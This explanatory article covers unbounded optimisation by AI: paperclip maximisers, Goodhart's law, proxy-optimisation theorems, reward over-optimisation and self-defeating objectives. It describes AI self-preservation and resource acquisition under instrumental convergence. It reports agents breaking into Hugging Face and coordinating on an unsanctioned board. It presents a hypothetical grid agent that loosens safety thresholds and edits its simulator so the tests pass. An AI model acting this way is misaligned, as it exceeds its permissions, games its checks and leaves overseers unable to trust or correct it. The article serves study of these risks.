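# How unbounded optimisation by AI might end: collapse, uniformity, opacity and gradual steering

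## What unbounded optimisation is, and four ways it might end

Unbounded optimisation means pursuing an objective with no level that counts as enough and no limit on effort, resources or side effects. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have discussed the idea since the early 2000s, often through a thought experiment in which a paperclip-making machine turns the whole world into paperclips and paperclip factories. An unbounded optimiser might instead break down because its objective contradicts itself, produce results that nobody can understand, or change its surroundings so slowly that nobody notices.

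### Objectives, utility and proxies

An objective is the quantity that developers build or train a system to increase, such as points in a game or minutes of video watched. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes what an agent wants with a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent can prefer the higher number. An agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so the theory has it compare expected utilities. For an action a,

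EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

which means: take the utility of each possible outcome o, multiply it by the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and add up the results. An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 9. An expected-utility maximiser prefers it to a guaranteed 8.

Few real AI systems work through this sum explicitly. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and a training procedure adjusts it to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model (a network trained to predict text) in a loop. The model reads its task and chooses an action, such as running some code. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Whether such an agent pursues anything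 as single-mindedly as a utility maximiser is an empirical question. Arguments about ideal maximisers apply to the agent only to the extent that it behaves like one.

The objective is also rarely what people want. Their true goal, such as happy users or good advice, is usually hard to measure, so developers substitute a measurable objective, called a proxy. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* gives the example of an AI that counts smiles as a proxy for human happiness and raises the count by reconfiguring people's faces. A real and much milder case is the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* discusses as an example of a proxy diverging from the true goal in training. This tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal once a system optimises it is called Goodhart's law.

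### Three things "unbounded" can mean

People who write about unbounded optimisation use "unbounded" in different senses, and a system can be unbounded in one sense but not in others.

"Unbounded" can describe the objective. If utility equals the number of paperclips, more is always better. Mathematicians use "bounded" slightly differently, which causes confusion. Suppose the utility of n paperclips is 1 − 1/(n + 1). That function never exceeds 1, which makes it bounded in the mathematical sense, but every extra paperclip still raises it, so the ceiling does not give the agent a point at which to stop.

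It can also describe the search. Kovarik (2024) considers agents that are assumed to be capable of "arbitrarily powerful optimisation", so the argument doesn't depend on a forecast of what future AI will be able to do. An unlimited search need not be dangerous. If a chess program could examine every possible game but could only make chess moves, it would play perfectly and leave the world outside the board alone.

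Finally, "unbounded" can describe the means, when nothing in the objective or the surroundings penalises the system for the resources it uses or the things it disturbs. The paperclip story depends mostly on this sense, which can apply even to an agent with a very modest goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates this with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent would not switch off after making them, because an expected-utility maximiser is never completely sure that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, or one clip may fail the specification, so it would use some spare resources to check repeatedly.

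An example with invented numbers shows why the agent does not stop. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose that after making the clips the agent is 99.9% sure of success. Stopping then has an expected utility of 0.999. If each recount would find and correct half of the remaining errors, one recount raises the expected utility to 0.9995 and a second raises it to 0.99975. Each check adds half as much as the one before, but always adds something. Since the agent cares about nothing else, it has a reason to build a better paperclip inspector even if the gain is only a billionth of a point.

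As Bostrom says, the agent keeps checking only if doing so has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility. In the example above, a penalty of 0.0001 per recount would make the agent stop after three. A deadline would help too, since an agent that must have 32 paperclips by noon can gain nothing by counting them at one o'clock. Still, the example shows that a small goal doesn't guarantee small effects. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, gives a ten-paperclip version as a case of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources into infrastructure, to humanity's detriment.

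### The paperclip maximiser and instrumental convergence

The better-known paperclip maximiser, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, dates from 2003. In March of that year Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, mentioned an AI devoted to making endless paperclips in a post to the Extropians mailing list. That summer *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) described a superintelligence that converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. It is unclear who had the idea first, because Bostrom probably wrote the paper some months before presenting it. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the goal. Yudkowsky has since explained that he had in mind developers who lose control of which goal their system ends up with, and a system whose accidental goal happens to be best satisfied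 by tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. His version is closer to how developers now make AI systems, since they shape a model's aims indirectly through training instead of writing them into the code.

Yudkowsky (2004) argued that learning would change only a machine's methods, not its goal: "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated." This was in an exchange on the SL4 mailing list in February 2004, where Keith Henson suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might branch out into report covers, or stop fastening papers together. Many people similarly expect that a machine clever enough to take over the world would see that paperclips are pointless. Bostrom's 2012 paper generalises Yudkowsky's point as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is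 about what is possible, and does not imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximiser.

The same paper explains why the choice of paperclips hardly matters. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to avoid being switched off, because fewer would then be made, and so does an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi. In an older example by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI Laboratory, a program takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that could help it settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about how the prime numbers are distributed.

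Resource acquisition is the part of the thesis most directly relevant to unbounded optimisation. Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to collect matter from elsewhere, to compute better plans or build stronger defences. With self-reproducing spacecraft, it would need only one successful launch, so even resources of little value to it could justify the effort. But expansion may be a waste of effort for an agent that lacks such technology or whose rivals have already taken the available resources.

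The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has challenged the thesis using decision theory, asking what an agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. Gallow concludes that most of Bostrom's list fails this test, and that we should not think it more likely than not that such an agent's choices will promote its survival or its acquisition of resources. One objection is that Gallow's models contain no actions resembling those on the list, and that they cover a single choice when the thesis is about getting into a better position for later choices. The disagreement is largely about what to average over. Nobody draws an AI's goals at random from all possible desires, and developers increasingly give agents long tasks in which access and computing power are useful.

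There is now some direct evidence from tasks of that kind. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, pointed out that they had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure for themselves because it might be generally useful. That is close to what Bostrom's thesis predicts. But this was a single incident, in which the agents' tasks happened to be impossible to solve legitimately, and it does not show that agents with other goals would behave the same way.

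### How hard is a system optimising?

Optimisation power is how strongly a process concentrates outcomes on those that score highest on its objective. Best-of-n selection is the simplest process for which one can calculate it. This process draws n answers from a language model, scores each one, and keeps the best. With n = 1, the answers follow the model's base distribution, the range of behaviour it shows before any optimisation. As n grows, high-scoring answers increasingly replace the rest.

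The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p is the base distribution and q the distribution after selection, then

KL(q ‖ p) = average over answers y drawn from q of ln( q(y) / p(y) ).

The measure is the logarithm of how many times more likely optimisation has made each answer, averaged over the answers the optimised system gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

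For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting that density into the definition gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

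For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, which means a typical selected answer is roughly 37 times as likely as before (e raised to 3.6). For n = 1,000 it is only 5.9 nats. Best-of-n is a weak optimiser because ten times as much sampling adds little more than 2 nats.

This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), although many papers have treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 scores higher. However many samples one takes, selection can at most make the answer always 1, a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing without limit. The formula overestimates the divergence when answers repeat, because a second copy of the same answer adds nothing to choose from. If no single answer has a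 probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 100 and δ of one in ten million, that is 0.002 nats, so the formula works well for long pieces of text but badly for yes-or-no questions.

The coin-like example also shows that when the number of possible answers is finite, a search of unlimited strength puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and the divergence stops growing. Any error in how the rule scores that answer then affects every output.

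Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n sampling. In tasks such as summarisation, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, it typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before performance on the true goal began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise, because it counts every change in a system's behaviour, including changes that do not improve the score.

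### Four outcomes

KL divergence measures how far a system has moved, but it does not measure what the world is like where the system ends up. Several separate literatures describe four rather different conditions it might end up in, including decision theory, research on the diversity of AI output, the study of evolved and machine-designed artefacts, and work on recommender systems.

Collapse is a breakdown of the optimiser's ability to pursue its objective. The objective may contain a contradiction, or the system may discover that tampering with its reward signal yields more reward than doing its task. Machine-learning researchers use "mode collapse" and "model collapse" for narrower problems, which can occur in systems that keep running.

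Homogenisation is a loss of variety, in the world or in a system's output, as one pattern displaces the others. If one arrangement of matter scores highest per unit of resources, a maximiser has a reason to repeat it everywhere. In the LessWrong Wiki example, the AI that counts smiles could end up "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces".

A result is opaque when it works but people cannot explain or predict it. Results can be opaque even when people know the optimiser's goal. Bostrom expects that people could predict a superintelligence's intermediate goals and still fail to foresee its plans for achieving them, which might even exploit physics that humans have not discovered.

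In gradual steering, an optimiser slowly changes people, data or institutions in steps too small to notice individually. An everyday example is a recommender system that shifts its users' tastes a little each week. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could erode human influence over whole societies without an abrupt takeover. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, it could weaken controls such as voting and consumer choice.

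These outcomes can occur together because they affect different things. Collapse happens to the optimiser, homogenisation and gradual steering happen to its surroundings, and opacity depends on who is trying to understand the result. A recommender could slowly steer its users towards the same few tastes, which would be homogenisation. If it then learned only from those users, it might lose the varied data it needed to work at all. Opacity would make either process harder to catch. The result might even look like success for a while. Bostrom warned in 2003 of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people would now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost.

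## Why strong optimisation pushes the world to extremes

Goodhart's law often applies because maximising a proxy means finding the highest-scoring cases, which tend to be unusual ones where nobody has checked whether the proxy still matches the goal.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy for a goal can go wrong. In the regressional form, choosing the highest score also selects for luck and measurement error, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. In the extremal form, very high scores occur only in conditions unlike those where the proxy and the goal agreed. In the causal form, the proxy and the goal rise together only because something else drives both, so raising the proxy directly brings the goal no closer. In the adversarial form, people or programs with other aims learn what the proxy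 is and game it. Most of the mathematics is about the regressional and extremal forms, which need only one optimiser and an imperfect proxy.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy often includes only some of the things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation. The world has L attributes that people care about, and true utility rises with each one. A cost function, which also rises with each attribute, limits what is possible, so past a certain point increasing one attribute means reducing another. Every attribute has a lower bound. An AI receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it changes the world continuously until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing about the route the AI takes.

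Their first theorem states that if this process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its lower bound, the AI could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four must add up to no more than 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the feed starts out diverse and good for its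 community but earns little:

| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Up to the second row, true utility rises with the proxy, so anyone who checked would conclude that the proxy works. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls below its starting level.

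True utility starts to fall after (5, 5, 5, 5) because raising an attribute takes more budget the higher it already is. At level s, each unit of increase takes about 2s units of budget, so one unit of budget adds 1/(2s) to utility. At the start, that is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so moving budget from diversity to revenue gains seven times what it loses. At level 5 the rates are equal, and every further transfer loses more than it gains. The loss is steepest at the end, where raising the proxy by 1%, from 14 to 14.14, lowers true utility by almost 12%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

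In this example, the floor at zero limits the damage. The second theorem gives the condition under which the damage can be unlimited. For any level of utility u, however low, consider the feasible states that are at least as good as u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which means, roughly, that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility down to u or below, provided the lower bound of a missing attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that an AI could push to its maximum while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

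The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the theorem and its weak point with a two-attribute example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Let x be happiness and y beauty, with true utility x + y and a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is x alone. However much beauty the optimiser gives up, x cannot exceed about 4.32. If beauty has a floor of 0, x and true utility both end at 4.25. If the floor is −100, true utility falls to about −95.7, because the optimiser gives up a hundred more units of beauty to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

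But with the floor at 0, a world that starts at (2, 2) has a true utility of 4, and optimising the proxy raises it to 4.25. Neth attributes this to the lower bound. The theorem shows only that proxy optimisation would be terrible if some missing attribute could fall far enough. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in such cases. For example, if an S-shaped function is applied to x + y to keep it between 0 and 1, the ranking of states stays the same and the optimiser still heads for the same corner, but the condition no longer holds. The theorem is also limited to proxies that leave out attributes, but a real proxy might count every attribute and get the weights wrong, or might measure something that merely correlates with what people want.

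Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Under Minimal Balance, the best possible world has at least one unmeasured attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the best world. Under Actual Balance, some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it sits at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then ends below the starting point. The recommender at (5, 5, 5, 5) meets this condition, since no feed with zero well-being can score above 17.3. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of worlds from better to worse, and it seems reasonable to believe of a society that already has some of most things people value. Like the original theorems, the result concerns the long run and doesn't show how soon the trouble starts.

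### How large errors decide the outcome

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy is wrong because it omits something. A proxy could instead be wrong because it measures the goal with noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error in the measure. What happens to G among the options with the very highest M depends on the tail of ξ, which is how quickly large errors become rare.

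For example, suppose a perfect candidate has G = 1, a worthless one has G = 0, and we accept only candidates whose measured score reaches a certain bar. If the bar is 3, the perfect candidate needs an error of at least 2 and the worthless one needs an error of at least 3. The table shows how many times more likely the perfect candidate is to be accepted.

| Distribution of the gap | Bar at 3 | Bar at 6 | Bar at 100 |
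|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 17 | 290 | about 10⁴³ |
| Exponential (rate 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law (density falling as x⁻³·⁵ from 1) | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.03 |

With normal errors, raising the selection threshold keeps increasing the perfect candidate's advantage. With exponential errors the advantage stays the same, so beyond a certain point extra selection achieves nothing. With power-law errors the advantage almost disappears, because any candidate that scores 100 has an enormous error, and one point of real quality hardly matters by comparison. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove corresponding results for goals spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal rises to a plateau if the gap between the measure and the goal is exponential, but if the gap follows a power law, it rises and then falls back to the average expected without selection.

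They call the plateau a weak Goodhart effect and the decline a strong one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the terms differently. There, the effect is benign if the measure stops correlating with the goal among the top scorers but the goal still approaches its maximum. This happens when the goal and the gap are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. The top scores are all just above the cutoff, so differences between them carry little information, but raising the cutoff still raises the goal. The effect is weak if the expected goal stays short of its maximum, and strong only if it approaches its minimum. By this stricter definition, even the power-law decline is weak, because the goal falls only to its average.

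Strong selection does worse than average only if large errors cluster where the goal is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the gap between measure and goal averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has its thickest tail where the goal is worst. Selecting on the measure then drives the expected goal to minus infinity. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of a strong effect, the errors also depend on the goal. Doubling the selection threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if the gap has a tail parameter of 3, but to a sixteenth if the parameter is 5, even though the tail is then lighter. So light tails are not always safe when errors depend on the goal.

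But if the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, the highest scores come mostly from real merit, and maximising the measure works very well.

Selecting too strictly can backfire when the gap between measure and goal is heavy-tailed. As a rough guide for this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the ordinary correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, this is about half of the candidates, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Best-of-1,000 sampling, a weak optimiser by most standards, keeps only the top 0.1%. These figures would be far too pessimistic if the errors were normally distributed.

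Heavy tails may be more likely when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose stated wishes drift towards whatever the system has already recommended. They drew 100,000 possible recommendation algorithms and scored them with a measure that was correct except that it underestimated this drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the algorithm with the highest measured score got only 986 on that goal, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that one toy simulation proves little about real recommenders.

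*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further and argues that a strong effect, in which true utility can fall without limit, is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The tail results support this claim only for certain combinations of goal and gap. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of which combinations real AI objectives have.

### Proxies that are almost right

A natural response is to improve the proxy. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate the proxy would have to be to rule out the worst outcome.

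They define an optimiser without saying how it works. It takes a value function g, a starting distribution over states of the world, and a number k for its optimising power, and returns a new distribution. With k = 0 nothing changes, and increasing k never lowers the expected value of g. As k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where g is arbitrarily close to its maximum, and the expected value of g approaches that maximum. A value function g is catastrophic for the human value function f if every such optimiser, from every starting distribution that gives each state some chance, eventually takes the expected value of f to its minimum.

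Suppose the world has finitely many states, each with a value from 0 to 1, and that training guarantees the AI's values differ from human values on at most a fraction β of them. If humans rate no state a perfect 1 and do not rate all states the same, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is enough to allow an error on one state. The proof constructs such a proxy by giving the state humans like least a value of 1 and leaving all other values unchanged.

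The paper's illustration is a railway junction where an AI sets two switches as two trains approach. Humans give 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 if only train 2 turns, 0.4 if only train 1 turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The AI's values agree on the first three states but put the crash at 1. One standard optimiser, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all four states start out equally likely, then:

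- at k = 0, expected human value is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.5;
- at k = 5 it is 0.38;
- at k = 10 it is about 0.26, and the chance of a crash has risen from 25% to 70%;
- at k = 30 it is 0.04, and it tends to 0 as k grows further.

With the correct values, k = 10 would have given 0.87. The AI is wrong about only one of the four states, but a strong optimiser spends nearly all its time in that state.

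If humans regard some states as perfect, the requirement loosens. As long as human ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about every perfect state and one more. If humans had rated "both straight" at 1, the AI would have needed to be wrong about half the states. But real systems have many states. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and no practical test could show that a system has the right value for every one. Cross and colleagues prove that when the states form a continuum and the value functions are continuous, a catastrophic proxy exists for any test that allows some error, however strict, because a spike in the proxy's value at the worst state can always be made thin enough for the test to miss.

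This result shows only that such a proxy can exist. Cross and colleagues say that the proxy they construct is "not particularly natural", and that under a strict test they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with humanity. No ordinary training process is designed to place a thin spike on exactly the worst state. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces, which Cross and colleagues do not attempt to supply.

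Their third model is less contrived and also fills the gap that Neth found in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Here the AI cares about every attribute that humans care about, but may trade them off at different rates than humans would. For example, a restaurant's AI buys ingredients on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It will not waste resources, so it ends up on the frontier where more of one means less of the other. But it could end up at any point on that frontier, depending on how it weighs the two, including the point where satisfaction is completely sacrificed for more meals. The result can therefore be as bad as the worst point on the frontier.

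The philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards extremal Goodhart as the closest thing to a formal argument that value is fragile, in the sense that any small error in an AI's goal would ruin a heavily optimised future. He does not find the argument airtight, since someone would have to explain when and why the correlation between the AI's values and ours breaks down. He adds that, taken at face value, it applies to people as well. No two people have exactly the same values, so most of us would count as paperclip maximisers to one another. Anyone who thinks that a future optimised by a different decent person would still be fairly good already believes that some differences in values are harmless.

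Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem by asking how much information about human preferences a safe objective would need. For a fixed objective that judges only outcomes, they prove that the number of bits is at least

(1/a) · D(V ‖ v).

Here each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these chances. V is the lowest value that counts as safe. v is the average value obtained by maximising an objective chosen in ignorance of human preferences, plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The factor 1/a appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to work as a long contingency plan.

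The bound depends heavily on v. With illustrative values of V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is tiny for AI training data. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they think a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the plan might need millions or billions of them. That implies safe outcomes are astronomically rare among all outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They extend it to allow perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Human preferences are more regular than that, and neural networks are good at learning such regularities.

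### Over-optimisation in language models

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and optimised a language model against them. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell. For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the gold score with d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and has the same shape as true utility in the recommender example.

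Researchers later found the same rise and fall in direct alignment methods, which train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. It also reports that evaluators that reason more are not necessarily harder to exploit.

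Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is now the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

The proof of the formula assumes a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation. It implies that the amount of optimisation worth doing grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the useful divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Optimisation beyond the useful amount exploits the proxy's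 errors.

It is less clear whether larger models reduce over-optimisation or make it worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews evidence that larger proxy reward models lead to higher gold scores, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimises less than a 1-billion one under direct alignment methods. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the model being optimised mattered little, though they tried only two sizes. But more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward more thoroughly, and end up with a higher proxy score and a lower true one. Scaling up usually brings both a better proxy and a stronger optimiser, which have opposite effects on over-optimisation.

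All these experiments stop at divergences far short of the limits in the theorems, so they cannot show what a much stronger optimiser would do. They do show that Goodhart's law operates in real language models at ordinary optimisation strengths and leads to a modest decline.

### The objection from deep learning

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The post argues that this isn't obviously true, but is likely when the objective pushes the specified variables to values that never normally occur. If they need only reach plausible values, the rest of the world may not have to change much. That is a fair restriction, although holding something *exactly* at an ordinary value can also be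 an extreme demand, as Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips shows.

A more fundamental objection is that deep learning does not work like the optimisation in these models. The parameters of a trained neural network mostly do not grow to extreme values, and in one theoretical limit, for very wide networks, the average parameter hardly changes during training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained extensively to predict text, but it shows no sign of preferring predictable text, and it would not pick the easiest training data if asked to choose its own. Similarly, human brains learn partly by reducing prediction errors, but people do not spend their lives in dark, silent rooms where nothing surprising happens.

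The point about parameters doesn't affect the theorems, which are about attributes of the world. A network with ordinary weights can still push those attributes to extremes, for example by emptying a warehouse. The point about GPT-3 is much stronger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that something pushes the proxy to its maximum by changing the world. Training does push hard on a score, but it produces a system whose behaviour scored well in training, and that system need not try to raise the score further. So the theorems do not apply to a model merely because its developers trained it intensively.

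These models apply to the extent that somebody, or the system itself, searches for high scores once the system is acting in the world. Best-of-n sampling is an explicit search of this kind, and the decline in true reward it causes has been measured. An agent that works for days to improve a number is also closer to the models than GPT-3 answering a question. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The reward left out the safety margin and the integrity of the tests, and the agent pushes both towards their minimum. The example is hypothetical, but it doesn't depend on the agent's parameters being extreme. Developers do have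 ways to hold an agent back, such as penalising KL divergence, updating the proxy, or using a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one.

The theorems track a single number, so they leave open what the world is like afterwards. A fall from 20 to 14.1, or from 0.5 towards 0, could mean a machine that has wrecked itself, a world full of copies of one thing, or a society that has changed too slowly for anyone to object.

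## When an objective defeats itself

The danger from strong optimisers might be self-limiting if they tended to wreck themselves before they could do other damage. Theorists have described several ways an agent could wreck itself. It may find that no option is best, take over its own reward signal, hold goals that conflict, lack grounds for trusting its successors, or use up something its objective depends on. The agent might then halt, act erratically, or settle into a stable degenerate state, in which it keeps running but no longer does anything resembling its task. Even if it eventually halts, it could cause harm before then.

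### No best option

An agent can only maximise an objective if there is a maximum to reach. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment that has none. The agent is rewarded only once, on the first day it takes a certain action, and the reward on day t is 1 − 1/t. Acting on day 2 earns 0.5 and acting on day 100 earns 0.99, so waiting another day always increases the reward. An agent that always waited for the larger reward would never act and would earn nothing, which is the worst possible result.

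The reward never exceeds 1, so a ceiling on utility does not solve this problem. The example lacks continuity, which means roughly that a long enough stretch of history determines the utility to within any chosen margin. Waiting a million days and then acting earns almost 1, while waiting forever earns 0, even though the first million days are identical. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous. Discounting later rewards is one way to make it continuous. If the agent values a reward 1% less for each day of delay, its best choice is to act on day 10 or day 11, which are equally good.

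An agent caught in this trap never collects its reward, but it still has the usual instrumental reasons to protect itself while it waits, because it loses everything if someone removes its chance to act.

Other difficulties arise when utility has no upper limit. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, although every prize is finite. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) points out that this makes the gamble better than every one of its outcomes. An agent that had won 1,024 units, or any other prize, would give it up to play again. If the largest prize were 2⁴⁰ units, about a trillion, the gamble would be worth only 41, and an agent offered one swap would keep any win of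 64 or more.

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano derives a contradiction from this kind of gamble without assuming that the agent has a utility function. The argument uses an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. A lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8, and so on. If each result is replaced with a coin toss between nothing and the next prize up, every replacement is an improvement, because the next prize is more than twice as good. But the new lottery still pays nothing half the time, the first prize a quarter of the time, the second an eighth of the time, and so on. If improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, the new lottery is better than the old one, even though the two are identical.

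The trouble is worse when both good and bad outcomes can be unlimited in size. Christiano constructs a lottery that comes out better than the status quo if its outcomes are grouped one way and worse if they are grouped another. A real program could not add up infinitely many terms, so it would have to stop at some point. After ten terms it would value the St Petersburg gamble at 10, and after a thousand terms at 1,000. Its choices between such gambles would depend on how long it calculated, so we should expect it to behave erratically rather than halt.

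Christiano considers bounded utility by far the easiest way out, but adds that one can't reject preferences simply because they are awkward. Commenters objected that the proof needs lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, so unbounded utilities might be harmless if very good outcomes were always unlikely enough, or if physics allowed only finitely many outcomes. Christiano replied that an ordinary person's uncertainty about how many happy people the universe contains may already behave like a St Petersburg gamble. The physical argument also requires certainty, because an agent that gave even a tiny probability to a universe with unlimited resources would face the infinite sums again.

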